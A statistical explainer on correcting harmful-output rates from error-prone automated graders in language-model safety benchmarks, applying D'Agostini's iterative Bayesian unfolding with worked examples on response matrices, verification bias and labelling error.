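# Correcting measured rates of harmful model outputs with iterative Bayesian unfolding

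## Harmful-output rates and the errors of automated graders

The harmful-output rate of a language model is the share of its responses to a stated set of prompts that people would judge harmful, such as usable instructions for making a nerve agent or working code for stealing passwords. Developers and outside testers use the rate to compare models and to check whether a safety measure has worked. Because one evaluation can produce thousands of responses, they usually have an automated grader judge them. The grader makes mistakes, so the share of responses it marks as harmful differs from the true share. Iterative Bayesian unfolding is a statistical procedure for correcting this kind of distortion. The physicist Giulio D'Agostini introduced it in 1995 for particle detectors. It estimates the true distribution from the distorted one and the probability of each kind of distortion.

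### From prompts to a reported rate

The measurement begins with a list of things a model ought not to do. For their benchmark, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wrote 510 descriptions of harmful behaviours. An attack method turns each description into prompts, often with wording designed to get past a model's refusals. The model under test answers every prompt, up to a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments). A classifier c then looks at each response together with the behaviour it was supposed to elicit, and returns 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The reported figure is the average of these verdicts over the N responses:

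reported rate = (1/N) Σ c(response, behaviour)

Papers on adversarial prompts call it the attack success rate. The more general name used here is the flagged rate, written p: the share of outputs that the grader calls harmful. (Many papers say "judge" for grader.)

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested commercial models on 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Its pipeline has a similar structure, with a more elaborate final stage. GPT-5.4-mini gave each response three scores from 0 to 1, for how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contained. The pipeline flagged a response only if all three scores passed their thresholds.

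Someone has to read a sample of responses to measure how accurate a grader is. The human verdict, usually a majority vote, serves as the reference label, and the true rate θ is the share of all outputs that people would label harmful in this way. θ therefore depends on the labelling standard. Under the HarmBench criteria, a response counts as harmful if it is a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour, even if the code in it would not run. Timm and colleagues required specific, actionable guidance. The same response can be harmful under one standard and harmless under the other, and statistical correction cannot remove that difference.

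### Two kinds of error

A grader can flag a harmless response or pass a harmful one. Its sensitivity, s, called recall in machine learning, is the probability that it flags a harmful response. Its false-positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags a harmless response. "Positive" always means harmful here. Some authors report the specificity, 1 − f, instead of f. The difference s − f, called Youden's J, equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts give no information about harm. The four probabilities s, 1 − s, f and 1 − f make up the grader's response matrix, which evaluators estimate from outputs that have both a reference label and a grader verdict.

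The rate s should be calculated over harmful responses and f over harmless ones, but published rates do not always use these denominators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its grader against expert labels on 270 responses and reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. Those figures match 10 and 26 responses out of all 270. With the right denominators, which can be derived from the published precision of 94.4%, both rates are about 13%.

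Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, provides the numbers for a worked example. Gao ran the HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 13B, on 596 responses from the benchmark's own validation set and compared its verdicts with the majority vote of three human annotators. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 (the share of flagged responses that were harmful), a recall of 0.974 and an accuracy of 0.901. The paper does not print the underlying counts, but these whole numbers reproduce all three figures:

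| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 263 | 7 | 270 |
| Harmless | 52 | 274 | 326 |
| Total | 315 | 281 | 596 |

These counts give s = 263/270 = 0.974, f = 52/326 = 0.16, and J = 0.814. The true rate in this sample is 45.3%, and the flagged rate is 52.9%. The counts are reconstructed and the classifier dates from 2024, so the example is more useful for showing the arithmetic than for describing the graders now in use.

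### How the errors distort the rate

A flagged response is either harmful and caught, or harmless and wrongly flagged. The first group makes up a share sθ of all responses. The second makes up f(1 − θ). Hence

p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + Jθ

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. It gives the expected flagged rate, and the flagged rate in a finite batch of responses varies around that value. The expected rate is a linear function of θ that goes from f when no responses are harmful to s when all of them are.

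Subtracting θ from both sides gives the error in the reported figure:

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ

The first term is the false alarms and the second is the missed harm. When θ is low there are many harmless responses to flag by mistake and little harm to miss, so the flagged rate comes out too high. When θ is high the balance reverses and it comes out too low. The two errors cancel at

θ* = f / (f + 1 − s)

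Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same crossing point in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for graders of correctness, where "positive" means a correct answer. In their example, a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above that.

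What counts as "low" therefore depends on the grader. For the HarmBench classifier θ* is 86%, so it overstates the harmful-output rate of almost any model one would want to test. If its error rates carried over unchanged, a model that never produced anything harmful would still get a reported rate of 16%. (They may well not carry over. A model that refuses everything in plain words is probably easier to grade than the mixture Gao used.)

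The pipeline that Timm and colleagues built errs in the other direction. They had red-teamers label 600 responses and found 89.0% agreement with the grader, nearly the same as the HarmBench classifier's 90.1%. But the grader had a false-positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the harmful responses, so the reported rate is too low whenever the true rate is above θ*, which is about 9% here. Agreement near 90% is therefore not enough to tell whether a reported rate is too high or too low. Requiring three scores to pass at once plausibly contributes to the misses, since each added condition can only remove flags. They drew two-thirds of the sample to balance flagged and unflagged responses, so the two error rates may be somewhat off for the full stream of outputs.

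Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak, a prompt technique for defeating a model's safeguards, as universal when its measured success rate exceeds 75% in at least one domain. With s = 0.764 and f = 0.023, the flagged rate reaches 75% only when the true rate is about 98%. The strongest jailbreaks probably draw out blatant responses that the grader catches more often than average, so the true rate needed to qualify is likely lower than 98%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as 75%.

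The crossing point also explains a pattern in a study unrelated to harm. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, and corrected the resulting rates with the Rogan–Gladen estimate, a closed-form inversion of the equation for p. The correction changed rates of 5 to 8% the most, and changed rates near 20% by less than a percentage point. The grader's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, which puts the crossing point θ* at 20%.

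### Graders that miss most of the harm

Gao also tested three general-purpose chat models as graders on the same 596 responses, giving each a short written rubric. Recall was 0.65 for Phi-3.5-mini, 0.17 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.06 for Qwen2.5-3B. These models are small, and Gao did not tune the rubric, so its wording may account for some of the missed harm. The published precision and recall imply that the three models flagged about 36%, 8% and 3% of the responses. The HarmBench classifier flagged 53%, and the true rate according to the human labels was 45%. A reader who saw only the flagged rates could mistake these differences between graders for differences between the models being tested.

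Because p always lies between f and s, a weak grader also shrinks the measured differences between models. If two models share the same s and f, the gap between their flagged rates is J times the gap between their true rates. A real improvement of ten percentage points appears as about eight with the HarmBench classifier, but as only half a point with Qwen2.5-3B, whose J is roughly 0.05. A difference that small is easily lost in sampling noise. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-transaction agents, similarly concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate when it comes from a grader that caught roughly a fifth of the failure patterns.

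### The precision shortcut

Gao recommends a cheaper correction, which is to multiply the flagged rate by the grader's precision. This requires human labels only for flagged responses. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) apply it in *A Coin Flip for Safety* to attack success rates like those in published work. They collected 6,642 labels, all for responses that a first automated grader had flagged, because most attack attempts fail and labelling the failures would have used up the budget. One of their attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

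Multiplying the measured success rate by the grader's precision does correct some of the error. Best-of-N gives a grader thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before this correction and the lowest after it, so an uncorrected ranking would have been badly wrong.

Precision is the harmful share of the flagged responses, sθ/p, so multiplying it by p gives sθ, the share of all responses that are harmful and that the grader caught. This omits the missed harm, (1 − s)θ. The result for the HarmBench classifier is 44.1%, close to the true rate of 45.3%, but for Qwen2.5-7B it is only about 8%. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not help graders with low recall. Labels on flagged responses alone cannot reveal the problem, because those responses include none of the missed harm.

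The second defect is less visible and does more damage. Precision depends on θ as well as on the grader:

precision = sθ / (sθ + f(1 − θ))

Precision changes with the harmful-output rate even when the grader's s and f stay the same, so a precision measured on one set of responses is wrong for a model with a different rate. The table shows this for the HarmBench classifier, with s = 0.974 and f = 0.16, across a range of true rates. The last column applies the precision of 0.835 that Gao measured.

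| True rate θ | Flagged rate p | Precision at this θ | p × 0.835 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.8% | 0.06 | 14.0% |
| 5% | 20.1% | 0.24 | 16.8% |
| 20% | 32.3% | 0.60 | 27.0% |
| 45.3% | 52.9% | 0.83 | 44.1% |
| 86% | 86.0% | 0.97 | 71.8% |
| 95% | 93.3% | 0.99 | 77.9% |

At a true rate of 5%, three in four flagged responses are harmless, and the shortcut gives an estimate more than three times the true rate. At a true rate of 86%, the uncorrected rate happens to be exact, and the correction introduces an error. Measuring precision again for every model under test would fix this defect but not the first. Sensitivity and false-positive rate are better suited to reuse across models because, by definition, neither depends on θ. It is harder to establish whether they stay the same in practice when the grader is applied to a model with a different writing style.

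### The physicists' version of the problem

Particle physicists face the same difficulty with more categories. A detector that measures energy sometimes records a particle in the wrong energy range or misses it, so the observed histogram is a distorted version of the true one. Estimating the true histogram from the observed one is called unfolding. D'Agostini (2010), in *Improved iterative Bayesian unfolding*, describes the true ranges as causes and the recorded ranges as effects, linked by a matrix of probabilities that each cause produces each effect. For a grader, the causes are "harmful" and "harmless", the effects are the two verdicts, and the matrix is the response matrix. The procedure starts with a guess at the true distribution, divides each observed count among its possible causes using Bayes' theorem, sums the shares for each cause to get a better guess, and repeats. *A High- and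 Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), an analysis of ATLAS detector data, calls this procedure the standard method for binned data in high-energy physics and notes that it is known in other fields as Lucy–Richardson deconvolution.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied D'Agostini's procedure to graders of harmful output. Work on correcting language-model graders has mostly relied on the Rogan–Gladen estimate and related methods. *Scalable Measurement Error Mitigation via Iterative Bayesian Unfolding* (2022) uses D'Agostini's procedure in another field, quantum computing, to correct errors in reading the string of bits at the end of a calculation.

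The nearest case involves text. In *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification*, Bunse, Moreo and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to predict the star ratings of Amazon book reviews, then used it to estimate the distribution of the five ratings in batches of 1,000 reviews. Machine-learning researchers call this task quantification. The paper builds on Bunse's earlier argument that quantification over ordered categories is the same problem as unfolding, and that two research communities had worked on it without knowing of each other. Over batches with every possible mix of ratings, counting the classifier's predictions gave an average error of 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1, and D'Agostini's procedure reduced it to 0.031.

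A simpler correction, which fits the same kind of matrix equation by least squares, did equally well on the reviews. A method that uses the classifier's probability scores instead of its predicted labels reached 0.022. On a second dataset, of telescope recordings in twelve energy classes, D'Agostini's procedure beat the simpler correction by 0.021 to 0.026. These results are decent evidence that the procedure works on a text classifier's mistakes, but little evidence that it works better than the alternatives. The design also made correction easier, because the authors varied the mix of ratings from batch to batch but drew every batch from the same pool of reviews. The classifier's error probabilities therefore stayed essentially fixed while the true distribution changed.

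## Estimating the response matrix from labelled outputs

The response matrix R has one column for each true category and one row for each verdict. Its entry R_ji is the probability that the grader gives verdict j to an output whose true category is i. In D'Agostini's notation, with true categories as causes C and verdicts as effects E, it is P(E_j | C_i). Every output has to end up in some row, so the entries in each column add up to one. For the HarmBench classifier and the 596 responses used earlier, the matrix is:

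| Verdict | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.974 | 0.160 |
| Not flagged | 0.026 | 0.840 |

Multiplying R by the true numbers of harmful and harmless outputs gives the expected number of each verdict. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, this classifier should flag about 241 outputs, of which 97 are harmful and 144 are harmless.

The numbers of causes and effects may differ. D'Agostini tested his program on simulated problems with ten causes and fourteen effects. A grader that scores outputs from 1 to 10 would have a matrix with ten rows and two columns, and keeping all ten scores preserves information that a threshold would discard. With more causes than effects, the verdicts alone do not determine the true distribution, so the answer depends partly on the starting guess.

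### Outputs without a verdict

D'Agostini adds one row to the matrix for particles that the detector fails to record, and labels it "trash". In grading, a similar row can hold outputs on which the grader returns no usable verdict. A language model used as a grader may refuse to grade an output, or may give an answer that matches none of the permitted labels. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a hate speech grader gave answers that matched no label 29 times on a set of about 7,800 texts and 124 times on a second set of 900.

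Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave four small models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the 800 responses into refusals, compliance and unclear text. The grader's safety layer declined 34 of them, which Dahir then labelled by hand. These were 14 of the 476 refusals (2.9%), 3 of the 51 compliant responses (5.9%) and 17 of the 273 unclear ones (6.2%). The rate was higher for compliant responses than for refusals, as one would expect if harmful text triggers the safety layer, but three cases are too few to establish this.

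Dropping these outputs distorts the rate whenever the grader gives no verdict more often in one category than in the other. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the grader gives no verdict on 10% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. That leaves 180 harmful outputs among 964, or 18.7% instead of 20%. D'Agostini corrects for this by dividing the estimated number in each category by its efficiency, the probability that an output in that category gets a verdict. Here the efficiency of the harmful category is 0.9, so the corrected number is 180 / 0.9 = 200.

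Evaluators know exactly how many outputs came back without a verdict, whereas physicists cannot directly count the particles their detectors miss. "No verdict" can therefore be a row of the matrix with its own observed count, and if harmful text is more likely to end up there, that count is evidence about θ. Missing verdicts also complicate comparisons between graders. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much graders' verdicts change when the prompt is reworded, warns that leaving out refusals means judging each grader on a different set of items, so it repeats the comparison on the items that every grader answered.

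### Outputs that do not belong in the test

D'Agostini also allows extra columns for background, which are events that the detector records but that did not come from the process under study. The procedure then estimates how many observed events came from each source of background. In a safety evaluation, background would be outputs that should not have been in the test, such as a response cut off by a server error. Tests of AI agents have more of these outputs because a run can fail when a tool or website breaks. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built language-model scanners to find such failures in transcripts.

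The unclear Somali responses are a borderline case. They make up a third of Dahir's data, and many are incoherent or in the wrong language. An evaluator could count them as harmless, since they don't help anyone do harm, or exclude them as failures of language skill. The evaluator should decide before labelling, because the choice changes the denominator of θ.

A background column is useful only if the verdicts can distinguish it from the others. A grader with two verdicts gives one independent number, the flagged rate, which cannot determine the shares of three categories. With such a grader, removing background by a fixed rule before grading is better.

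### Counting, and the Dirichlet distribution

The simplest estimate of R is a set of proportions. Of the n_i labelled outputs in category i, count the number n_ji that received verdict j, and divide:

R_ji ≈ n_ji / n_i

Physicists get these counts from simulation, which can supply a large number of events in every category. Evaluators have to pay people to read outputs, so their counts are often small and the proportions uncertain. In his 2010 version of the procedure, D'Agostini therefore replaced each column of proportions with a Dirichlet distribution. This is a probability distribution over sets of positive numbers that add up to one, so each draw from it is a possible column. It has one parameter α_j for each verdict, and learning from data is a matter of addition:

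α_j = (prior value) + n_ji

If the Dirichlet parameters α_j for a column sum to A, R_ji has mean α_j / A and variance α_j (A − α_j) / (A² (A + 1)). Setting the prior value to 1 for every verdict makes all possible columns equally likely a priori. With two verdicts, the Dirichlet distribution reduces to the beta distribution.

The harmful column of the 596-response example has counts of 263 and 7. Adding 1 to each gives parameters of 264 and 8, so the mean sensitivity is 264/272 = 0.971, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The prior has little effect with 270 labels, and simple counting gives a similar estimate of 0.974.

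### What a count of zero means

Simple counting assigns zero probability to a verdict that never occurred. The Dirichlet prior prevents this by giving every cell a small positive probability. D'Agostini remarks that "not all zeros are the same", and whether the prior's correction is right depends on why the cell is empty.

The HarmBench classifier, as Gao ran it, returns whichever of the words "Yes" and "No" is more probable. It always gives a verdict, so its response matrix doesn't need a row for missing verdicts. A chat model that writes its answer freely can fail to give a verdict, which requires a third row. If it gave a verdict on all 270 harmful outputs, and each of the three rows in that column had a prior value of 1, the estimated probability of no verdict would be 1/273, or 0.4%, with a 95% upper limit of 1.1%.

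Zero counts matter more in small samples. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that would shift power, checked its grader on 60 responses. Most annotators labelled 6 of them harmful, but the grader labelled none harmful. Simple counting gives a sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0%, which would mean the grader can never flag anything. A prior value of 1 gives a mean sensitivity of 12.5%, with a 95% upper limit of 35%. This mean comes almost entirely from the prior, so the sensible response is to label more harmful outputs. Uncertainty estimates should still account for the zero count. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, found no false positives in its labelled sample. It drew specificity values from a distribution based on the Jeffreys prior, whose prior value is ½, instead of treating specificity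 as exactly 1.

When there are many verdicts, a prior value of 1 per cell gives too much probability to empty cells. D'Agostini gives the example of 100 simulated events spread over twelve effects, six of which are empty. Each empty cell gets 0.9% of the probability, and together they get 5.4%. He suggests a prior value of 2/ν, where ν is the number of effects, which reduces the total to 1.0%. He then shifts probability towards the empty cells nearest the occupied ones, because detectors rarely make very large errors. This last step suits graders less well because large errors are plausible for them. For example, a grader that mistakes a harmful answer for a refusal may give it the lowest score on the scale.

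### Smoothing the matrix

Zhu, Marini and colleagues (2025), in *Response Matrix Estimation in Unfolding Differential Cross Sections*, compared counting with four smoothing methods, which use information from neighbouring energies. They simulated a detector with 40 true ranges and 40 recorded ones, estimated the matrix's 1,600 entries from 100,000 events, and repeated this 1,000 times. Counting gave the noisiest entries at high energies, where events were scarce, and two of the smoothing methods were more accurate than counting throughout. The best method assumed that the detector's error has the same shape at every energy and differs only in its centre and width, which was exactly true in this simulation. In a second, more realistic simulation, the same method gave different results from the others at low energies.

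A better matrix usually gave a better unfolded result, but the size of the improvement depended on the unfolding method. With D'Agostini's procedure, the differences were small after 5 or 30 iterations and clearer after 5,000. Plain least squares reversed the ranking, with the noisy counted matrix giving the best results and the true matrix some of the worst. The true matrix was so close to having no inverse that tiny fluctuations in the data caused large errors in the result, and the random noise in the counted matrix happened to make the result more stable.

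There is no reason here to smooth a two-category matrix, because it has no neighbouring categories to borrow information from. Smoothing could help with a ten-point score and several severity levels, where a few hundred labels leave many cells nearly empty. But it assumes that adjacent levels produce similar errors, which may not hold for a language model.

### Which outputs to label

Each column describes how the grader classifies outputs from one true category, so the labelled outputs in that category must be representative of it. A random sample of all outputs achieves this but is inefficient when harm is rare, since 600 random outputs from a model with a 2% harmful-output rate would include only about 12 harmful ones.

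Sampling by true category also works. An evaluator might take 300 outputs already known to be harmful and 300 known to be harmless, and grade them all. The proportion of harmful outputs in this sample is artificial, but no column of the response matrix depends on it. It can be hard to find harmful outputs that resemble those the grader will be used on. Mohl and colleagues found few real flaws in their development transcripts, so they altered tasks to create some. They used these synthetic cases to develop their scanners but left them out of the final measurement, which was sensible because a planted flaw may be easier to spot than a natural one.

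Labelling only flagged outputs gives the grader's precision but does not determine s or f. In the 596-response example, labelling the 315 flagged responses would show that 263 were harmful, so sθ = 0.441 and f(1 − θ) = 0.087. These two equations have three unknowns, so any true rate from 44% to 91% would fit, with sensitivity falling from 100% to 48% as the true rate rises.

A common compromise is to label a fixed number of flagged outputs and a fixed number of unflagged ones. These labels identify the matrix if each is weighted by the number of outputs it represents, rather than simply counted. If a grader flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs and annotators read 200 from each group, each labelled output represents 5 outputs in the flagged group and 45 in the unflagged group.

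| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, not flagged | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, not flagged | s | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled outputs | 160 | 4 | 40 | 196 | 97.6% | 16.9% |
| Weight | 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 | | |
| Estimated totals | 800 | 180 | 200 | 8,820 | 81.6% | 2.2% |

The unweighted rates are inconsistent with the data. A grader with a false-positive rate of 16.9% and a sensitivity of 97.6% should flag at least 16.9% of outputs, but this one flagged 10%.

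Medical statisticians know this error as partial verification bias, because doctors tend to order the definitive test mainly for patients who have already tested positive. The weighting in the table is equivalent to a correction by Begg and Greenes that Arifin and Yusof (2025) explain in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*. If N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, and h₊ and h₋ are the harmful shares that annotators find in each group, then

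s = N₊h₊ / (N₊h₊ + N₋h₋)

f = N₊(1 − h₊) / (N₊(1 − h₊) + N₋(1 − h₋))

The data come from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Doctors followed up 427 of the 1,423 positive scans with the definitive test, but only 44 of the 1,265 negative ones. Correcting for this difference lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 0.975 to 0.819 and raised its estimated specificity from 0.144 to 0.592.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a literature review, checked 120 of the 1,870 records that its screening rule had included and 120 of the 840 it had excluded. These equal samples under-represented the included records, which were the larger group. Weighting for group size raised the rule's estimated sensitivity from 87.2% to 93.8% and lowered its estimated specificity from 70.8% to 52.1%.

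The correction assumes that, within each group, the choice of what to label does not depend on the true category. Doctors may break this assumption by testing the patients who look ill. For the heart scans, a method that does not make this assumption estimated the sensitivity at 0.712 instead of 0.819. In simulations of medical records, *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) found that sensitivity estimates were too low when the choice of records to check depended on the outcome. An evaluator can satisfy the assumption by choosing outputs at random within each group, provided that annotators do not skip the most disturbing ones.

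Because of the weighting, the sensitivity estimate in the table depends heavily on four harmful outputs that the classifier missed, each counted 45 times. If the annotators had found eight, the estimate would have been 69%. *Counting the Uncounted* reduced this problem by labelling a larger share of outputs where its classifier's probabilities indicated more uncertainty, then weighting each label accordingly.

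The prior belongs on h₊ and h₋. Drawing values of each from its beta distribution and converting every pair with the formulas above gives a realistic spread for s and f. The weighted totals should not be used as counts in a Dirichlet distribution, because that would treat 400 labels as 10,000.

### When the reference labels are wrong

The reference labels, treated so far as the truth, depend on who assigns them, because people often disagree about harm. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Between human annotators, it was 0.42 in *PowerBench* and 0.57 in *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark of national-security risks. At these levels of agreement, a second panel of annotators would probably label a fair number of outputs differently and produce a different matrix.

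Part of the disagreement is about where to set the cut-off for harm. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, scores harm from 1 to 5 and counts 3 or more as harmful. A score of 3 covers content related to the request that lacks the necessary precautions or disclaimers. Moving the cut-off to 4 would shift all such outputs from the harmful column to the harmless one, changing θ and both columns of R. Graders probably also find these outputs the hardest to label, so a matrix estimated with one cut-off should not be used with another.

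The effect of labelling errors depends on whether the grader makes the same errors. Suppose a grader has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true false-positive rate of 10%, and 20% of the outputs in the labelled sample are really harmful. The annotators miss 10% of the harmful outputs and wrongly label 5% of the harmless ones as harmful, so they label 22% of the sample as harmful. In the last row of the table, the grader repeats all the annotators' mistakes, which is the largest possible overlap.

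| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Measured, unrelated errors | 75% | 12% | 0.63 |
| Measured, shared errors | 100% | 5% | 0.95 |

The grader looks worse than it is when its errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, and better than it is when they share errors. Correcting the grader's rate on the labelled sample with either measured matrix gives the annotators' 22%, but the two matrices give different results on a new model. If 2% of that model's outputs are truly harmful, the grader flags 11.6%. Correcting this with the matrix from unrelated errors gives slightly less than zero, while the matrix from shared errors gives 6.8%, close to the 6.7% that the annotators would report. The corrected rate can therefore be wrong despite an excellent measured J if the annotators and the grader are wrong about the same outputs.

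Annotators should label outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts, because seeing them can lead annotators to make the same errors as the grader. The people who labelled the test set for Mohl and colleagues could see the scanners' results. Dahir found that the grader and the human agreed on all 74 responses checked, but did the check with the grader's label and reasoning visible. Dahir also notes that most of these responses were easy to classify.

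Checking one model grader against another is a weak substitute for human labels. *Before Retrieval Begins* used GPT-4o to grade GPT-4.1, a model from the same developer, and had Claude re-grade 125 responses to check for leniency. The two graders agreed on 98.4% of them, which is good evidence against favouritism but doesn't rule out mistakes that both graders make. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, had pairs of students and three large models rank small models' responses by harmfulness. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the large models scored 0.70 to 0.79 with one another but only 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. People also called more responses harmful than the large models did. The students scored only 0.66 against two experts, so they were not a perfect standard either.

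### Different kinds of output in one column

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence for models that take spoken requests, reports a more careful check of its grader. The grader is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Annotators labelled 500 responses from five models, with and without the defence. They did not know which model had produced each response or how the grader had classified it. The grader flagged 43 of the 314 responses the annotators labelled safe and missed 3 of the 186 they labelled unsafe, so f = 13.7% and s = 98.4%.

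In all 43 false positives, the model clearly refused and then wrote something harmless on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous, how to prevent the harm, or what legitimate alternatives exist. Lin and colleagues conclude that the grader reacts to the topic and that their reported attack success rates are upper bounds. The second conclusion is reasonable for the average rate, because with these values of s and f the grader overstates any true rate below about 89%.

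The pattern also shows that f is an average over different kinds of harmless output. A model that refuses in one short sentence would probably trigger far fewer false alarms than one that refuses and then explains itself, even if both were equally safe. Zhu and colleagues explain that the physicists' matrix has the same weakness. Each entry averages the detector's response over everything in a true range, so it depends on how events are distributed within that range. This dependence grows as the range gets wider, and "harmless" is a very wide range. The remedy they describe is to unfold into narrower ranges and merge them afterwards. For a grader, that could mean separate columns for brief refusals and for refusals followed by discussion, but a yes-or-no verdict carries too little information to estimate all the shares. Estimating them would require a grader that returns scores or several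 kinds of verdict, and enough labels to estimate each column.

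## The iterative Bayesian update

Once evaluators have a response matrix and a count of each verdict, they have to infer the true categories from the verdicts. In *PyUnfold*, a Python package for iterative unfolding, Bourbeau and Hampel-Arias (2018) compare this to inferring diseases from symptoms. To judge what a fever means, a doctor needs to know how often each disease causes fever and how common each disease is. Similarly, the response matrix gives how often each true category leads to each verdict, but the evaluator doesn't know how common each category is and is trying to find out. In *A multidimensional unfolding method based on Bayes' theorem*, D'Agostini (1995) starts with a guess of how common each category is and then uses the data to improve it.

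### The steps

Let n_j be the number of outputs with verdict j, and P_i the current estimate of the share of outputs in true category i. As before, R_ji is the probability that an output in category i gets verdict j.

1. Choose starting shares P_i that add up to one. With no better information, D'Agostini gives every category the same share.

2. Use Bayes' theorem to compute the probability that an output with verdict j belongs to category i:

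   q_ij = R_ji P_i / Σ_l R_jl P_l

3. Divide the outputs with each verdict among the categories in these proportions, and add up what each category receives:

   x_i = Σ_j q_ij n_j

4. Divide each x_i by the category's efficiency, ε_i = Σ_j R_ji, where the sum covers only the verdicts that were counted. If "no verdict" has its own row and count, every ε_i is 1.

5. Convert the results to shares, P_i = x_i / Σ_l x_l, and return to step 2 with these as the new guess.

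Each iteration uses the same response matrix and updates only the guess. In 1995 D'Agostini stopped iterating when two successive results were close enough, as measured by chi-squared. His 2010 revision keeps these steps but replaces single estimates with random draws to calculate uncertainties.

### A three-category example

Suppose a grader sorts outputs into harmless, partly harmful and fully harmful, with this response matrix:

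| Verdict | Truly harmless | Truly partly harmful | Truly fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Partly harmful | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Fully harmful | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The model under test produces 10,000 outputs, of which 90% are harmless, 7% partly harmful and 3% fully harmful. The expected verdicts are 8,284 harmless, 1,156 partly harmful and 560 fully harmful. An evaluator who did not correct the verdicts would report that 17.2% of outputs were at least partly harmful, when the true figure is 10%.

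Start with one third in each category. The three entries in the "harmless" row add up to 1.18, so an output with that verdict has a probability of 0.90/1.18 = 76% of being harmless, 21% of being partly harmful and 3% of being fully harmful. Doing the same for the other verdicts divides the outputs as follows, rounded to whole numbers:

| Verdict | Outputs | Assigned to harmless | Assigned to partly harmful | Assigned to fully harmful |
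|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8,284 | 6,318 | 1,755 | 211 |
| Partly harmful | 1,156 | 116 | 795 | 246 |
| Fully harmful | 560 | 11 | 110 | 439 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,445 | 2,660 | 895 |

The first estimate is therefore 64.4%, 26.6% and 9.0%. It is poor because the uniform guess overstates how common partly harmful outputs are. The procedure classes 1,755 of the outputs with a "harmless" verdict as partly harmful, although only 175 of them are.

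The second iteration is easier to follow in a different form, which Betancourt (2010), in *A Comment on “A multidimensional unfolding method based on Bayes' theorem”*, derives from D'Agostini's formulas. Combining the steps gives

new x_i = (x_i / ε_i) Σ_j R_ji (n_j / m_j), where m_j = Σ_l R_jl x_l

Here m_j is the number of outputs that would get verdict j if the current estimate were correct. The update multiplies each category's estimated share by a weighted average of the ratios of observed to predicted verdict counts. The weights are the probabilities that an output in that category gets each verdict. The first estimate predicts 6,492 harmless, 2,131 partly harmful and 1,377 fully harmful verdicts, so the ratios are 1.276, 0.543 and 0.407. The update multiplies the harmless share by 0.90 × 1.276 + 0.08 × 0.543 + 0.02 × 0.407 = 1.200, which raises it from 64.4% to 77.3%. When the predicted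 counts match the observed counts, every ratio is 1 and the estimate stops changing.

| Iteration | Harmless | Partly harmful | Fully harmful | At least partly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 26.6% | 9.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 77.3% | 18.6% | 4.1% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 11.1% | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 88.9% | 8.8% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
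| 20 | 89.7% | 7.6% | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| Limit | 90.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% |

The estimate approaches the true distribution slowly. In later iterations, the remaining error shrinks by only about a tenth each time, and it takes about 45 iterations for all three shares to be correct to a tenth of a percentage point. The fully harmful share also overshoots its true value of 3%, dropping to 2.0% at the sixth iteration before rising back, so an individual category can temporarily move away from its true value.

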